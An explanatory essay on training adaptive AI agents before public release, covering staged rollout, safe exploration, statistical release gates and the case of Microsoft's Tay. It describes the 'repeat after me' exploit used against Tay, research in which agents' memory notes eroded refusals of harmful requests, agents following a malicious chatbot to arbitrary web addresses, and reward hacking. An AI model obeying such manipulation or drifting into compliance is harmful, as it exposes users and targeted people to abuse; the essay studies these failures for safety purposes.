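# Training adaptive agents in controlled environments before public use

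## Adaptive agents, controlled environments and stages of release

An adaptive agent is a system that acts and then changes its later behaviour in response to what happens. For example, a learning thermostat at first heats a house to whatever temperature the occupants choose. After they turn the dial up at half past six several mornings in a row, it starts warming the house at six by itself. Two initially identical units will run the heating differently after a winter in different homes, and the manufacturer will not have tested either one in its later state.

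The gap between the system a developer tests and the system people later meet does little harm in a thermostat, but it matters more when an agent steers a car, advises patients or spends money. One remedy is to start the agent's learning in a controlled environment, such as a simulator or closed trial, where the developer limits who or what the agent meets and what its mistakes can damage. But the agent will mostly learn about that environment, and it may learn about the public late or slowly.

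### Learning by reward

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trying actions and favouring those that earn more reward. Reward is a number. For the thermostat, it might fall by one whenever somebody overrides the setting, and by a little for each unit of energy used. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. Researchers write it π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in situation s, and the agent learns by changing π to increase the total reward it can expect. The baseline policy is the existing, trusted way of acting, here a fixed heating timetable, against which the owner would compare a new policy.

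An agent has to try a cooler bedroom to find out whether it would bother anyone. Exploration means trying actions with uncertain results in order to learn from them. Bieger, Thórisson and Garrett (2014), in *Raising AI*, taught simple learning programs to cross a 15-by-15 grid and solve a small sliding puzzle with an exploration rate of 0.25, which under the usual scheme makes one move in four random. A bad random move on a grid wastes a fraction of a second, but the same rate would be unacceptable for an agent choosing drug doses. That difference is much of the reason for using controlled environments.

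The three researchers also give a chess example of a badly chosen reward. If a tutor awards points for capturing pieces, the pupil may pass up a certain win to capture more pieces in a longer game. Reward hacking means earning reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

### Frozen, retrained or always learning

A frozen model is one whose parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, do not change while people use it. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the 1990s, learned by playing itself and then competed with its learning switched off. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, call this pattern "train-then-fix" and find it in most of reinforcement learning's famous successes, including AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol.

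In periodic retraining, the developer keeps the system in use fixed and replaces it at intervals with a version trained on newer data. Each replacement begins as a checkpoint, a saved version of a model at one point in its training. Developers can test a checkpoint before releasing it and return to the old one if the new one performs poorly. In continual learning, the agent keeps changing during use and has no final version, so a test result describes the agent only as it was when tested.

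Some systems sit awkwardly between these arrangements. Cursor, a code-completion service, needs only an hour and a half to two hours to release a version and gather the data for the next, which is periodic retraining by definition and close to continual learning in practice. Agents built on language models raise a different difficulty, because many of them keep written notes on past tasks and consult the notes on new ones. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, write such an agent's output as

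y = π_θ([x; M(x)])

where x is the new task, M(x) the notes that the agent retrieves for it and θ the model's parameters. The parameters stay fixed, so the model is frozen. The store of notes M can keep growing, however, and the agent as a whole is then adaptive. If a developer tests the model with an empty M, the result covers the agent's first day at work and not much beyond it.

### The ladder from simulator to public

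A developer can put a system through any of several stages between starting the training code and general release, but few systems go through all of them.

| Stage | Realism | People exposed | Reversing an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Only as good as the model of the world behind it | None | Restart the simulation |
| Recorded data | Real events, but only for actions somebody actually took | None directly | Discard the policy |
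| Staff or paid testers | Real people who know they are testing | Tens to thousands | Usually possible, since the developer knows who they are |
| Volunteers | Real use, by people who chose to take part | Hundreds to many thousands | Partial |
| Small share of the public | Ordinary use | One per cent of 100 million users is a million people | Easy for the software, often impossible for its effects |
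| Everyone | Ordinary use, with every rare case and hostile user | All users, and bystanders | As above, on a larger scale |

Realism rises unevenly from row to row. A simulator can estimate what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, though the estimate may be wrong. Recorded data come from the real world, but they can't show the outcome of an action nobody tried. Hospital records, for example, show how patients fared on the doses doctors gave, but the outcome of any other dose is guesswork.

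Policies learned in a simulator perform worse in the real world, a problem called the sim-to-real gap. Friction and mass are hard to model exactly, real sensors respond with delays, and robots wear out. Behdin and colleagues point out that methods for narrowing the gap still greatly reduce real-world trial and error, citing a robot-grasping study that needed 5,000 real attempts where earlier work had needed 580,000.

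Closed trials with live systems catch faults that a simulator would miss. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, describes a trial that Google ran with three Singaporean agencies on agents that operate a computer through its screen. When filling in applications for social assistance, the agent often added personal details that the form did not need. When the testers considered the threat of a malicious chatbot, they found that the agent sometimes went to arbitrary web addresses when instructed to. IMDA recommends making test settings as close to live conditions as possible, but tells organisations to weigh this against the risk of prematurely giving an agent tools that affect the real world.

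The table's last column is the easiest to misjudge, because restoring an old checkpoint may take only minutes but does not undo the effects of advice that people have already followed.

A staged rollout expands a system's users, powers or territory in steps, each conditional on the results of the last. A release gate is the test a new version must pass before more people are exposed to it. If no result could stop the next step, the steps only delay full exposure. Gates suit fixed checkpoints better than continual learners, which keep changing after they pass. The developer of a continual learner must therefore either repeat the test or limit how far the agent can change between tests.

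### Learning, users and powers

A developer can expand in stages where the agent learns, who uses it, and how much it may do on its own. People often fail to distinguish these, although a system can be restricted in one respect and unrestricted in another. For example, a chatbot might talk to millions of people without learning from any of them, while an agent that has only ten trusted users and cannot alter files might still learn bad behavior from those users.

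The most familiar way to stage a release is by user. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists phased access as an example of a safety measure, where registered users get access first and others follow if monitoring goes well.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the scales used to grade agents' powers back to a ten-level scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. A recent scale, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), has five levels, each named after the human's role. An operator directs every action, and a collaborator shares the planning and the work. A consultant supplies expertise and preferences while the agent leads, an approver steps in only when the agent fails or reaches a risky step, and an observer can watch and press an emergency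 stop. IMDA distinguishes this kind of autonomy from an agent's "action-space", the set of things its tools and permissions allow it to do. An agent that decides everything for itself but can only read files may be safer than one that periodically asks permission but can move money.

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, introduced AI coding assistants in stages from October 2025, limiting both who could use them and what they could do. At first only its own employees could use them, on systems that were not critical infrastructure, and without connections to outside tools. Developers in other agencies come next, followed by contractors. During the first phase, constant requests for approval were tiring the human approvers, so GovTech changed its plan and let users run the assistants inside sandboxes, sealed-off parts of the computer where some commands need no approval.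 The sandboxes partly replaced human approval as a safeguard, giving the assistants more autonomy in a more controlled environment.

IMDA's advice on gradual rollout covers restricting the users, the tools and the systems exposed, but not where the agent learns, which may matter most for an adaptive agent.

### Turing's child machine

The idea of training a machine before putting it to use is older than the term "artificial intelligence". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) guessed that a machine able to pass for a human in conversation would need at most about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people would need about fifty years, even if they discarded nothing. He suggested instead writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it.

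Turing's teaching method is recognisably reinforcement learning. The machine should become less likely to repeat whatever shortly preceded a punishment signal, and more likely to repeat whatever led to a reward. He thought teaching through rewards alone would be very slow, so he wanted the teacher to give instructions in a symbolic language as well. He also recommended a random element, for much the same reason that modern designers give for exploration. He joked that the machine would need private tuition because the other children at school would make excessive fun of it.

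Turing wanted to save programming time and was not addressing safety, but two of his remarks are relevant to it. He expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". He also divided the making of an adult mind into its initial state, its education, and other experience that is not education. An adaptive agent starts to have this other experience when it is released to the public.

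### The laboratory upbringing and its two assumptions

In *Safe Baby AGI*, Bieger, Thórisson and Wang (2015) based a safety proposal on the child machine. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means a system that can handle environments its designers did not foresee. They argued that theorists will never be able to guarantee the safety of AGI, in reply to researchers who wanted to slow or stop work on it until such a guarantee existed. An adaptive system's behaviour depends on its experience as well as its design, and nobody can specify in advance everything it will experience. They said that even someone with the full source code could not predict the system's behaviour over the middle or long term.

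They then argue that this is less alarming than it sounds, because any such system will start with too little knowledge and too few resources to deceive its keepers. Even in the most dramatic forecasts, it does not go from harmless to catastrophic in a single step, so developers will have time to watch, reset or stop it. They add that developers control the system's education, and that it is unlikely to contemplate using skills it does not have and has never practised. A related proposal by the researcher Bas Steunebrink, which the Future of Life Institute describes, would also grow an agent from "baby beginnings" and test it in complex, unforeseen environments instead of trusting a mathematical proof alone.

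The claim about guarantees is too broad. One can prove limits on how badly a learner will do if its environment meets stated assumptions, but nobody can prove that the world will keep meeting them. The argument survives this correction, but it then depends mainly on the assumptions that early systems are harmless and that lessons from the laboratory will continue to hold.

The first assumption fits today's language models poorly. Bieger and colleagues pictured a system that starts out ignorant and becomes formidable if it learns to read and gains access to the internet. Developers of language models begin with a vast quantity of text, much of it from the internet, and only afterwards set the model to learn from its own actions. An agent may therefore already be able to write software and explain chemistry when it starts learning from experience. Its harmlessness also depends on what it is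 allowed to do. A weak agent with authority to issue payments can do more damage than a highly capable one in a sandbox. The assumption still holds for agents that do start from nothing, such as a controller learning to run a machine in simulation.

*Raising AI* notes that teaching a task in parts works only if the learner does not suffer from catastrophic interference, in which learning a new task wipes out the old ones. More recent experiments show that an early lesson can also stop reliably guiding the agent's behavior while it is still stored in the model. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) took a coding agent that refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code, gave it three rounds of ordinary software problems, and let it write down strategies that had worked. When it could consult those strategies, it refused 54.4% of the requests, although the model's parameters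 had not changed.

Zhao and colleagues found the same drift in seven language models whose notes came entirely from harmless tasks. GPT-4o's compliance with a set of harmful requests to web-browsing agents rose from 37% to 51%. To check whether longer prompts were the cause, the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of equal length, and compliance was 38%. In household tasks, the rates rose early and stayed above their starting level in every model. These models now have successors, so the percentages are dated, but a shift that appeared in all seven is hard to dismiss.

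This result is a particular problem for the laboratory school, because the agents had trained only on harmless tasks, roughly what a careful guardian would choose. Zhao and colleagues explain that such experience teaches an agent to carry out requests but gives it no practice in refusing them. Adding examples of refusal reduced the harm but also made the agents turn down legitimate requests. Designers of a controlled environment therefore have to include some of the trouble the agent will meet outside, and they have to guess what that will be.

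Bieger and colleagues argue that developers should control the environment in which an adaptive agent first learns. Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky later argued the same in writing about Tay, the chatbot released to learn from Twitter. Behdin and colleagues hold that the real world is richer than any training phase, so an agent that still receives a reward signal in use should never stop learning from it. A developer could control the early lessons and still let the agent learn in use, but the two groups disagree about where the effort and the risk should go.

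## How much caution slows learning

Any limit on how often an agent may depart from the baseline policy, or on what it may try, delays its discovery of a better policy. Theorists can calculate this delay quite closely when the possible losses are small and recoverable, but their calculations are much less reassuring when the losses could be disastrous.

### Safe exploration and its limits

Amodei and colleagues describe the problem of safe exploration in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). The usual exploration methods pick actions at random or assume the best about untried ones, and neither approach steers the agent away from danger. Yet a little prior knowledge often helps a lot in identifying dangerous actions. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers could buy a tiger or a book about them, and needs to know almost nothing about tigers to see that the book is safer.

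Engineers often program safety knowledge by hand. For example, a helicopter that is learning to fly might have a fixed routine that takes over and climbs whenever the ground is too close. This works if the designers can list everything that might go wrong, which they are unlikely to manage for an agent that runs a power grid.

Simulation reduces the need for a list, because simulated crashes do no damage. But no simulator captures every complex situation, so Amodei and colleagues expected that some real-world exploration would still be necessary. They suggested that an agent might learn about danger in simulation and then explore more conservatively in the real world. *Absolutist AI* (2023) is more sceptical, arguing that some risk of an extremely harmful action remains after release however good the sandbox training is, and that an agent that keeps exploring will keep taking actions that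 are not the best available.

In bounded exploration, the agent can take any action inside a region where even its worst action is recoverable. A drone can experiment freely high above the ground because a person or another program has time to rescue it. A related method allows any dive that a trusted policy could pull out of. Both methods require developers to know where the safe region ends. They can use altitude to mark that boundary for a drone, but they have no comparable measure for a chatbot.

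Human oversight doesn't require knowing in advance where it is safe to explore, because the agent asks a person before doing anything risky. However, the agent may explore too often or too fast for anyone to keep up, as tired approvers at GovTech found with coding assistants. The agent also has to recognise which actions are risky, and it needs something safe to do while it waits for an answer. People also neglect oversight. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) reports that American accident investigators found that Uber's self-driving unit had an oversight mechanism before a crash but rarely used it.

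### What happens to an agent that tries everything

Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that an agent can always return to an earlier situation, so no mistake is permanent. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) dropped this assumption and asked what happens to an agent that explores enough to guarantee that it eventually acts optimally.

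The agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. It is "asymptotically optimal" if, in every environment that a computer program could describe, its expected reward approaches the best obtainable from its current position. This standard is lenient, since an agent stuck in a trap meets it by doing as well as the trap allows. The theorem also relies on the "No Heaven" assumption that the true environment offers no way to secure near-maximal reward forever.

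Under these conditions, with probability 1, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent eventually stops getting recognisable chances to bring it about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to. The three researchers count that loss as incapacitation for an advanced agent in the real world. For example, if an autopilot has no way left to crash an aircraft, it probably no longer controls the aircraft.

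For the proof, suppose the agent has tried some manoeuvre n times and given up on it. There is a computable world that matches everything the agent has seen so far, but in which the next attempt brings maximal reward forever. An agent with a guarantee for every computable world must allow for this world, so it must try again, and the same argument applies after the next failure. The agent therefore keeps trying every manoeuvre forever. If each attempt has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving m attempts is at most (1 − ε)^m. With ε at one in a thousand, this bound is 37% after 1,000 attempts and under 1% after 5,000.

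I would be wrong to read this as a forecast for any particular product.

The result does not establish when the agent will be destroyed, and it applies only to agents with a guarantee that no system in use has. An agent with a weaker guarantee can stop exploring. Cohen and his co-authors give the example of an agent choosing between an action that always gives a reward of ½ and one that gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or else gives 0 forever. The agent starts with a probability of ½ that the second action will never give a reward, so an early try is worth the reward it forgoes. If it tries at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability of "never" rises to 102/103, and from then on the agent expects another attempt to lose more reward than it gains. The agent gives up for good and may be wrong to do so, a risk that any cautious learner accepts.

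Cohen and colleagues also built an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. It is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from the mentor. They proved that the probability of a handover falls to zero over time and that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, who need not be an expert. They tested Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid where an agent that entered a trap lost 30 points on every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee scored higher than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on only 6.7% of steps.

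That is a small sacrifice for safety, but a developer would struggle to provide a mentor who knows the traps perfectly. The protection also covers only exploration, so Mentee could still end up in disaster by doing what it wrongly believed was best.

The case for first training agents in a protected environment comes from a comparison with childhood. Parents try to keep a child's surroundings safe to explore: "Breaking an arm is fine; breaking a neck is not." By the time the protection ends, the child should know enough to judge which unknowns are too dangerous to investigate. The theorem rules out unlimited self-directed exploration in a dangerous world, but it does not prove that a protected environment would teach an agent to make that judgement.

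### A budget for experiments

The price of caution is easier to calculate where mistakes are recoverable. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company called Zonlex that wants to try new versions of its web page but cannot afford to fall more than 10% below its current revenue at any time. They treat this as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of several actions and sees only the reward of the one it chose. Action 0 is the baseline, with average reward μ_0, and there are K alternatives. If I_s is the action chosen at step s, the learner must satisfy

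μ_{I_1} + μ_{I_2} + … + μ_{I_t} ≥ (1 − α) μ_0 t, for every t

where α is the fraction of the baseline's earnings that the learner may sacrifice.

Each baseline step adds αμ_0 to a budget for experiments, and a trial that earns nothing uses up (1 − α)μ_0. With α = 0.05, the learner therefore needs 19 baseline steps for each such trial, so one step in 20 can be a trial. With α = 0.01, it needs 99, so one step in 100 can be a trial. More generally, if the worst possible trial earns a fraction w of what the baseline earns, trials can make up a share α/(1 − w) of all steps.

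| Worst result of a trial | α = 0.05 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of a baseline step's reward | 1 step in 2 | 1 step in 10 |
| Nothing | 1 in 20 | 1 in 100 |
| A loss equal to 100 baseline steps | 1 in 2,020 | 1 in 10,100 |

The last row goes beyond the model of Wu and his co-authors, in which average rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it shows how quickly a serious possible loss uses up the allowance. A simulator or closed trial can therefore speed up learning by removing the worst candidates early, so that the agent can try the remaining ones far more often within the allowance.

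These rates apply at the start, when the learner has no information about the alternatives. The algorithm that Wu and colleagues propose keeps a range of plausible average rewards for each action and favours the action whose range has the highest top end. Before trying that action, it recalculates the budget using the bottom of each range, and plays the baseline instead if the budget could turn negative. As evidence for a good alternative accumulates, its range narrows and the budget check blocks it less often.

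Theorists measure the cost as regret, the reward lost compared with choosing the best action every time. Over n steps the algorithm's regret is

R_n = O(√(nKL) + KL/(αμ_0))

where O hides constant factors and L grows only logarithmically with n. An ordinary learner without the constraint pays the first term, and the second is the price of caution. Tightening α from 0.05 to 0.01 multiplies that price by five. Ignoring constants, the second term is the larger until n reaches KL/(αμ_0)². With four alternatives and μ_0 = 0.5, this takes 1,600L steps at α = 0.1 and 160,000L at α = 0.01. A busy website may get through that many in days or weeks, while a hospital ward may never do so.

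Wu and his co-authors also proved that no algorithm can avoid a penalty of order K/(αμ_0) in the worst case, so their algorithm is close to the best possible. Saving up first and experimenting later is much worse, because it multiplies the regret by about 1/(αμ_0) instead of adding a term. If small trials are acceptable, a developer should therefore spread them out from early on. If an adversary chooses the rewards, the penalty for their method rises to order KL²/(αμ_0)², and they leave open whether a better method could reduce it.

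In the later *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016), actions share measurable features, so trying one gives information about others, and the reward lost to caution no longer grows with time. This loss is smaller when the baseline is close to optimal. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends the constraint to tasks in which an action affects later situations. The original guarantee concerns average rewards and does not account for bad luck. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) instead applies the constraint to the rewards the learner actually receives.

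### Testing a new policy on old records

A developer may want evidence that a new policy beats the baseline before releasing it at all. Suppose each outcome gets a score between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the true average lies no more than ε below the observed average, with confidence 1 − δ, if the number of independent outcomes is

n = ln(1/δ)/(2ε²)

For δ = 0.05, this comes to about 3,750 outcomes when ε = 0.02 and about 15,000 when ε = 0.01, so halving the margin quadruples the data needed. A policy that scores 0.52 against a known baseline of 0.50 needs about 3,750 outcomes before its lower bound reaches the baseline. With that many, a policy whose true advantage is exactly 0.02 would still fail about half the time by chance. About 15,000 outcomes are enough to give it a 95% chance of passing.

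Collecting the data takes even longer when trials are tightly limited. At one trial every 20 steps, collecting 3,750 outcomes takes 75,000 steps, and at one every 100 it takes 375,000. A service that makes 1,000 decisions a day would need two and a half months at the first rate and just over a year at the second.

Old records can shorten the wait. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, calculated a lower bound on a new policy's performance without running it. They used importance weighting, which gives more weight to recorded events that the new policy would have made more likely. If the old policy showed a certain advertisement 10% of the time and the new one would show it 50% of the time, each recorded showing counts five times. For a sequence of T decisions the weights multiply:

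w = π_new(a_1|s_1)/π_old(a_1|s_1) × … × π_new(a_T|s_T)/π_old(a_T|s_T)

Multiplying twenty weights of 5 gives about 95 trillion. Hoeffding's bound is useless with values this large, because the data required grow with the square of the largest possible value. On Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a car with a weak engine must rock its way out of a valley, 100,000 recorded runs gave a lower bound of −5,831,000 for a score that must lie between 0 and 1. Thomas and his co-authors derived a bound that caps extreme values, which remains valid because capping can only lower the estimate. Their bound was 0.154, compared with an observed average of 0.191.

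Another test applied the method to advertising, using a simulator built from a large company's website data. The old policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one about 0.086. It took 2 million visitor records to show with 95% confidence that the new policy was better. The real site had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, so collecting that many records would have taken perhaps a week or two, without having to use the new policy on any of them.

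In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), the same researchers used the bound to decide whether to release a new policy. Their algorithm uses a fifth of the records to find one promising candidate and the rest to test it. If the candidate's lower bound is below the baseline, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" and the old policy stays. It tests only one candidate because testing two on the same records can double the chance of approving a bad one. On Mountain Car, the strict version needed 900 recorded runs to find an improvement, or 400 when it also limited how far the candidate could depart from the old policy. A version that approximated the distribution of errors needed as few as 50. Bad approvals stayed below 0.6%, although the setting allowed 5%, so the test was more cautious than the setting required.

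For an agent with frequent updates, the chance of at least one bad approval grows with each release. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected the original paper's limit on this chance from 2δ over any number of releases to kδ over k releases. At δ = 0.05, the corrected limit reaches 100% after 20 releases and so gives no assurance. A service updating every two hours would reach that point in 40 hours. Dividing the 5% equally among 20 planned releases keeps the total chance at or below 5% and only doubles the data needed for each, to about 7,500 outcomes at a margin of 0.02. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026), which applies similar gates to teams of AI agents, sets no limit on the number of releases and allots δ/2^κ to release number κ. By Hoeffding's formula, the twentieth release would then need about 21,000 outcomes at the same margin.

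### Recent ways to make caution cheaper

Several newer methods need less data because they keep the baseline where evidence is limited. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) describes an early version, which copies the baseline's behaviour for any action that appears too rarely in the records. In *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025), the new policy abstains in uncertain cases and the baseline takes over. In simulations with at least 1,000 records, this method found larger improvements, and found them more often, than two variants of the 2015 method. With 500 or fewer records, a simpler method without this caution did better.

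*A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems* (2026) compares the data needed for different goals. Finding the best treatment for every type of person requires confidence about every type. Improving on a policy that treats everyone alike requires confidence only that one type benefits from the treatment and another does worse with it. A developer who needs only some improvement can therefore release an agent sooner.

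The same logic now applies to language models, where a common way to improve output is to generate N answers and keep the one that scores best. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) gives a rule that uses more than one answer only if a lower bound shows an improvement. However, the rule's no-harm guarantee holds exactly only in the limit of unlimited data.

*Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* uses a bound that accounts for the variance of outcomes. For a margin of 0.02 at 95% confidence, a bound of this kind requires about 820 outcomes if their variance is 0.01, but about 5,400 at the highest possible variance, which is more than the 3,750 required by Hoeffding's bound. It can therefore reduce the number of outcomes needed, depending on the task, but all of these methods still require evidence about actions the baseline avoids.

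### Harms that nobody has seen yet

Average scores can hide a rare harm. If a harm has probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives its 95% upper limit. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact formula for small medical studies, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). When n is large, the limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

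It takes 3,000 trials without a harmful event to conclude with 95% confidence that such events occur less than once in 1,000 trials. If one occurs during testing, the requirement rises to about 4,740 trials. If a thousand staff testers each run one clean trial, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 333. Even a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean a thousand harmful events in a million uses, and lowering the limit to one in a million takes 3 million clean trials. Proving a driverless car safe requires enormous mileages for the same reason.

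The count is also only as reliable as the search for harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. Three thousand brief conversations with a chatbot could all appear harmless even if the chatbot encouraged an unhealthy dependence that took months to develop.

### When people and agents change each other

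All these guarantees depend on the future resembling the past. Thomas and his co-authors warn that their guarantees are only approximate when it doesn't, and mention that advertisers often retrain their systems daily because conditions change. Behdin and colleagues list four sources of change after release. The agent's own actions alter its surroundings, as when a recommender system gradually changes what its users like. Outside conditions such as seasons and markets change, developers and regulators revise the agent's goals, and situations arise that never occurred in training.

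Tests on old records are especially unreliable when the agent itself changes how people behave. The records describe people who had dealt with the old policy, and people who deal with a new one may behave differently. Conservative bandits have a related weakness, because they depend on the baseline's average reward staying fixed. If the baseline gets worse while the learner relies on it, the learner will overestimate its budget.

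Continual learning also makes the rule of three less informative. If an agent updates after every trial, the developer can at most use 3,000 clean trials to put an upper limit on the average harm rate of the versions tested.

The methods also protect only what somebody measures. Zonlex's constraint protects its revenue, so a page that misled customers into buying more would satisfy it. A developer can add a penalty for complaints, but not for harms that users never notice or never attribute to the agent.

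The assumption that trials are independent is the easiest one to break without noticing. Suppose 30 testers each hold 100 conversations with an agent. Conversations with the same tester tend to be similar. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.1, the usual statistical correction reduces the 3,000 trials to the equivalent of about 275 independent ones. Finding no harm in those trials then limits the harm rate to roughly 1 in 90 instead of 1 in 1,000. Failures after release may also be correlated, since millions of people use the same model and a hostile user who finds a weakness can tell others how to exploit it.

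## Tay, the chatbot released to learn from Twitter

Hostile users found a weakness in Microsoft's chatbot Tay on its first day in public, and within minutes one of them posted instructions for exploiting it. There is little evidence that Tay's worst output came from learning, although people often cite it as proof that an adaptive agent should not learn from the public.

### Sixteen hours on Twitter

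Microsoft released Tay on 23 March 2016. The bot imitated the slang of a 19-year-old American and was intended for 18- to 24-year-olds in the United States. It ran on the messaging services Kik and GroupMe as well as on Twitter, where anyone could read its replies. Fortune (2016) reported Microsoft's pitch as "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets."

Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice-president, explained the project two days later in *Learning from Tay’s introduction*. The company already had a chatbot, XiaoIce, with about 40 million users in China, and wanted to know whether a similar one would appeal to people in a very different culture.

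On the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016), Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed the day from tweets and message-board posts. At 11:00 a thread about Tay appeared on a section of the anonymous message board 4chan whose users enjoy provoking people with mainstream views. They goaded the bot more or less at random for nearly six hours, which amused them but had little effect. At about 16:50 a Twitter user discovered by accident that Tay would repeat whatever followed the phrase "repeat after me". Five minutes later, someone posted instructions and a demonstration on 4chan.

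Tay was soon posting praise of Hitler and abuse of feminists. It signed off shortly after midnight, and Microsoft kept it offline. In about 16 hours it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, according to The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), an average of 100 a minute. It had also gained over 50,000 followers, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016). Some of the tweets attacked individual people, as a commentary from Santa Clara University points out, and those people had not agreed to take part in an experiment. Microsoft deleted many of the tweets, but users had already saved and shared screenshots.

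Almost a week later, Microsoft accidentally switched Tay back on while working on it (Snopes, 2016). The bot got stuck in a loop and sent the same message several times a second to more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft was testing a system that was still connected to the public, so this second failure could happen without learning or hostile users.

### What Microsoft had tested

Microsoft developed Tay in stages. Lee wrote that the team had built in a lot of filtering, run extensive studies with diverse groups of users and stress-tested the bot under a variety of conditions. Once the team was comfortable with the results, it chose Twitter to reach a massive group of users, whose conversations were supposed to make the AI "better and better". Microsoft therefore went from test users to everyone on Twitter without first trying Tay on volunteers or a small share of the public.

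The tests also included few, if any, hostile users. According to Lee, the stress tests were meant to make talking to Tay a positive experience. People who hope to enjoy a chatbot will try different things from people who want a screenshot of it praising Hitler. The good experience of XiaoIce's 40 million users was strong evidence about people like them, but little evidence about a crowd of American pranksters who shared their discoveries.

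BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* cites sources at Microsoft as saying that Tay had some filters for vulgarity and the like. Thomas found that it also had a prepared response about Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the video-game industry. But according to Fortune, it apparently had no automatic filter for racist labels. Hand-written protections like these cover only the problems their designers anticipated.

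They also have to cover every way of producing the output. In one exchange that BuzzFeed News reproduced, a user tried to draw Tay into an anti-Semitic remark and the bot declined to comment. The user then got Tay to make the remark by using "repeat after me".

### Where the offensive tweets came from

Microsoft's explanation changed within days. The company first said of Tay, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate", which suggested that users had taught it to be offensive. In his post, Lee instead attributed the offensive tweets to a coordinated attack that exploited "a vulnerability", which he did not identify. Outsiders had to work out the mechanism from the tweets, and they disagreed about what it was.

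Users dictated much of Tay's worst material. After searching Tay's tweets, The Verge's reporter concluded that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had typed. *Repeat After Me* (2016), from the security blog flyingpenguin, analysed tens of thousands of tweets and found that dictation almost always explained the objectionable ones. Users could then screenshot only the last line of the exchange, so that Tay appeared to have composed it. They also sent Tay pictures of Hitler to exploit a game in which it circled a face in a photograph and added a caption.

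Thomas first believed that phrases users dictated to Tay entered its vocabulary and resurfaced in later conversations, but he withdrew the claim after looking for examples and finding none. In Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), he suggested that the repeat command was left over from ALICE, an old open-source chatbot library. This was a guess, and he acknowledged that he had no access to Tay's code. A program that only repeats a sentence on command has not learned from it, because its later behaviour does not change.

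In the more familiar account, Tay absorbed abuse from some users and repeated it to others. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) gives this account, and *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) also describes Tay as learning from its users. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, lists the case as "Tay Poisoning" and names Microsoft as the reporter. This gives the entry some weight, since Microsoft could examine its own system. However, the entry's references are Lee's post, two incident databases and the IEEE Spectrum article, so it may contain no independent evidence.

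The usual example of learned abuse is Tay's answer when asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist: "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". No user had dictated this answer, but nobody has traced it to anything a user taught Tay that day. Thomas thought it looked like the normal output of a program that links related words from a large body of text without understanding them. Within 15 hours Tay also called feminism a "cancer" and said it loved feminism, so users had evidently not taught it a consistent set of views.

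Smerity argued in *TayAndYou* that Tay was already toxic before release. Many of its most noticed replies, witty or offensive, seemed to be near copies of old tweets, including one from a month earlier, and Smerity thought Tay might not have learned from its conversations at all. This would explain why MIT Technology Review's reporter received an offensive reply about Taylor Swift after merely doubting that Tay could summarise an encyclopaedia entry. But a few matching tweets cannot show how the whole system worked. Microsoft said it had "modeled, cleaned, and filtered" the public data behind Tay, which also drew on material written by professional comedians, as New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* notes.

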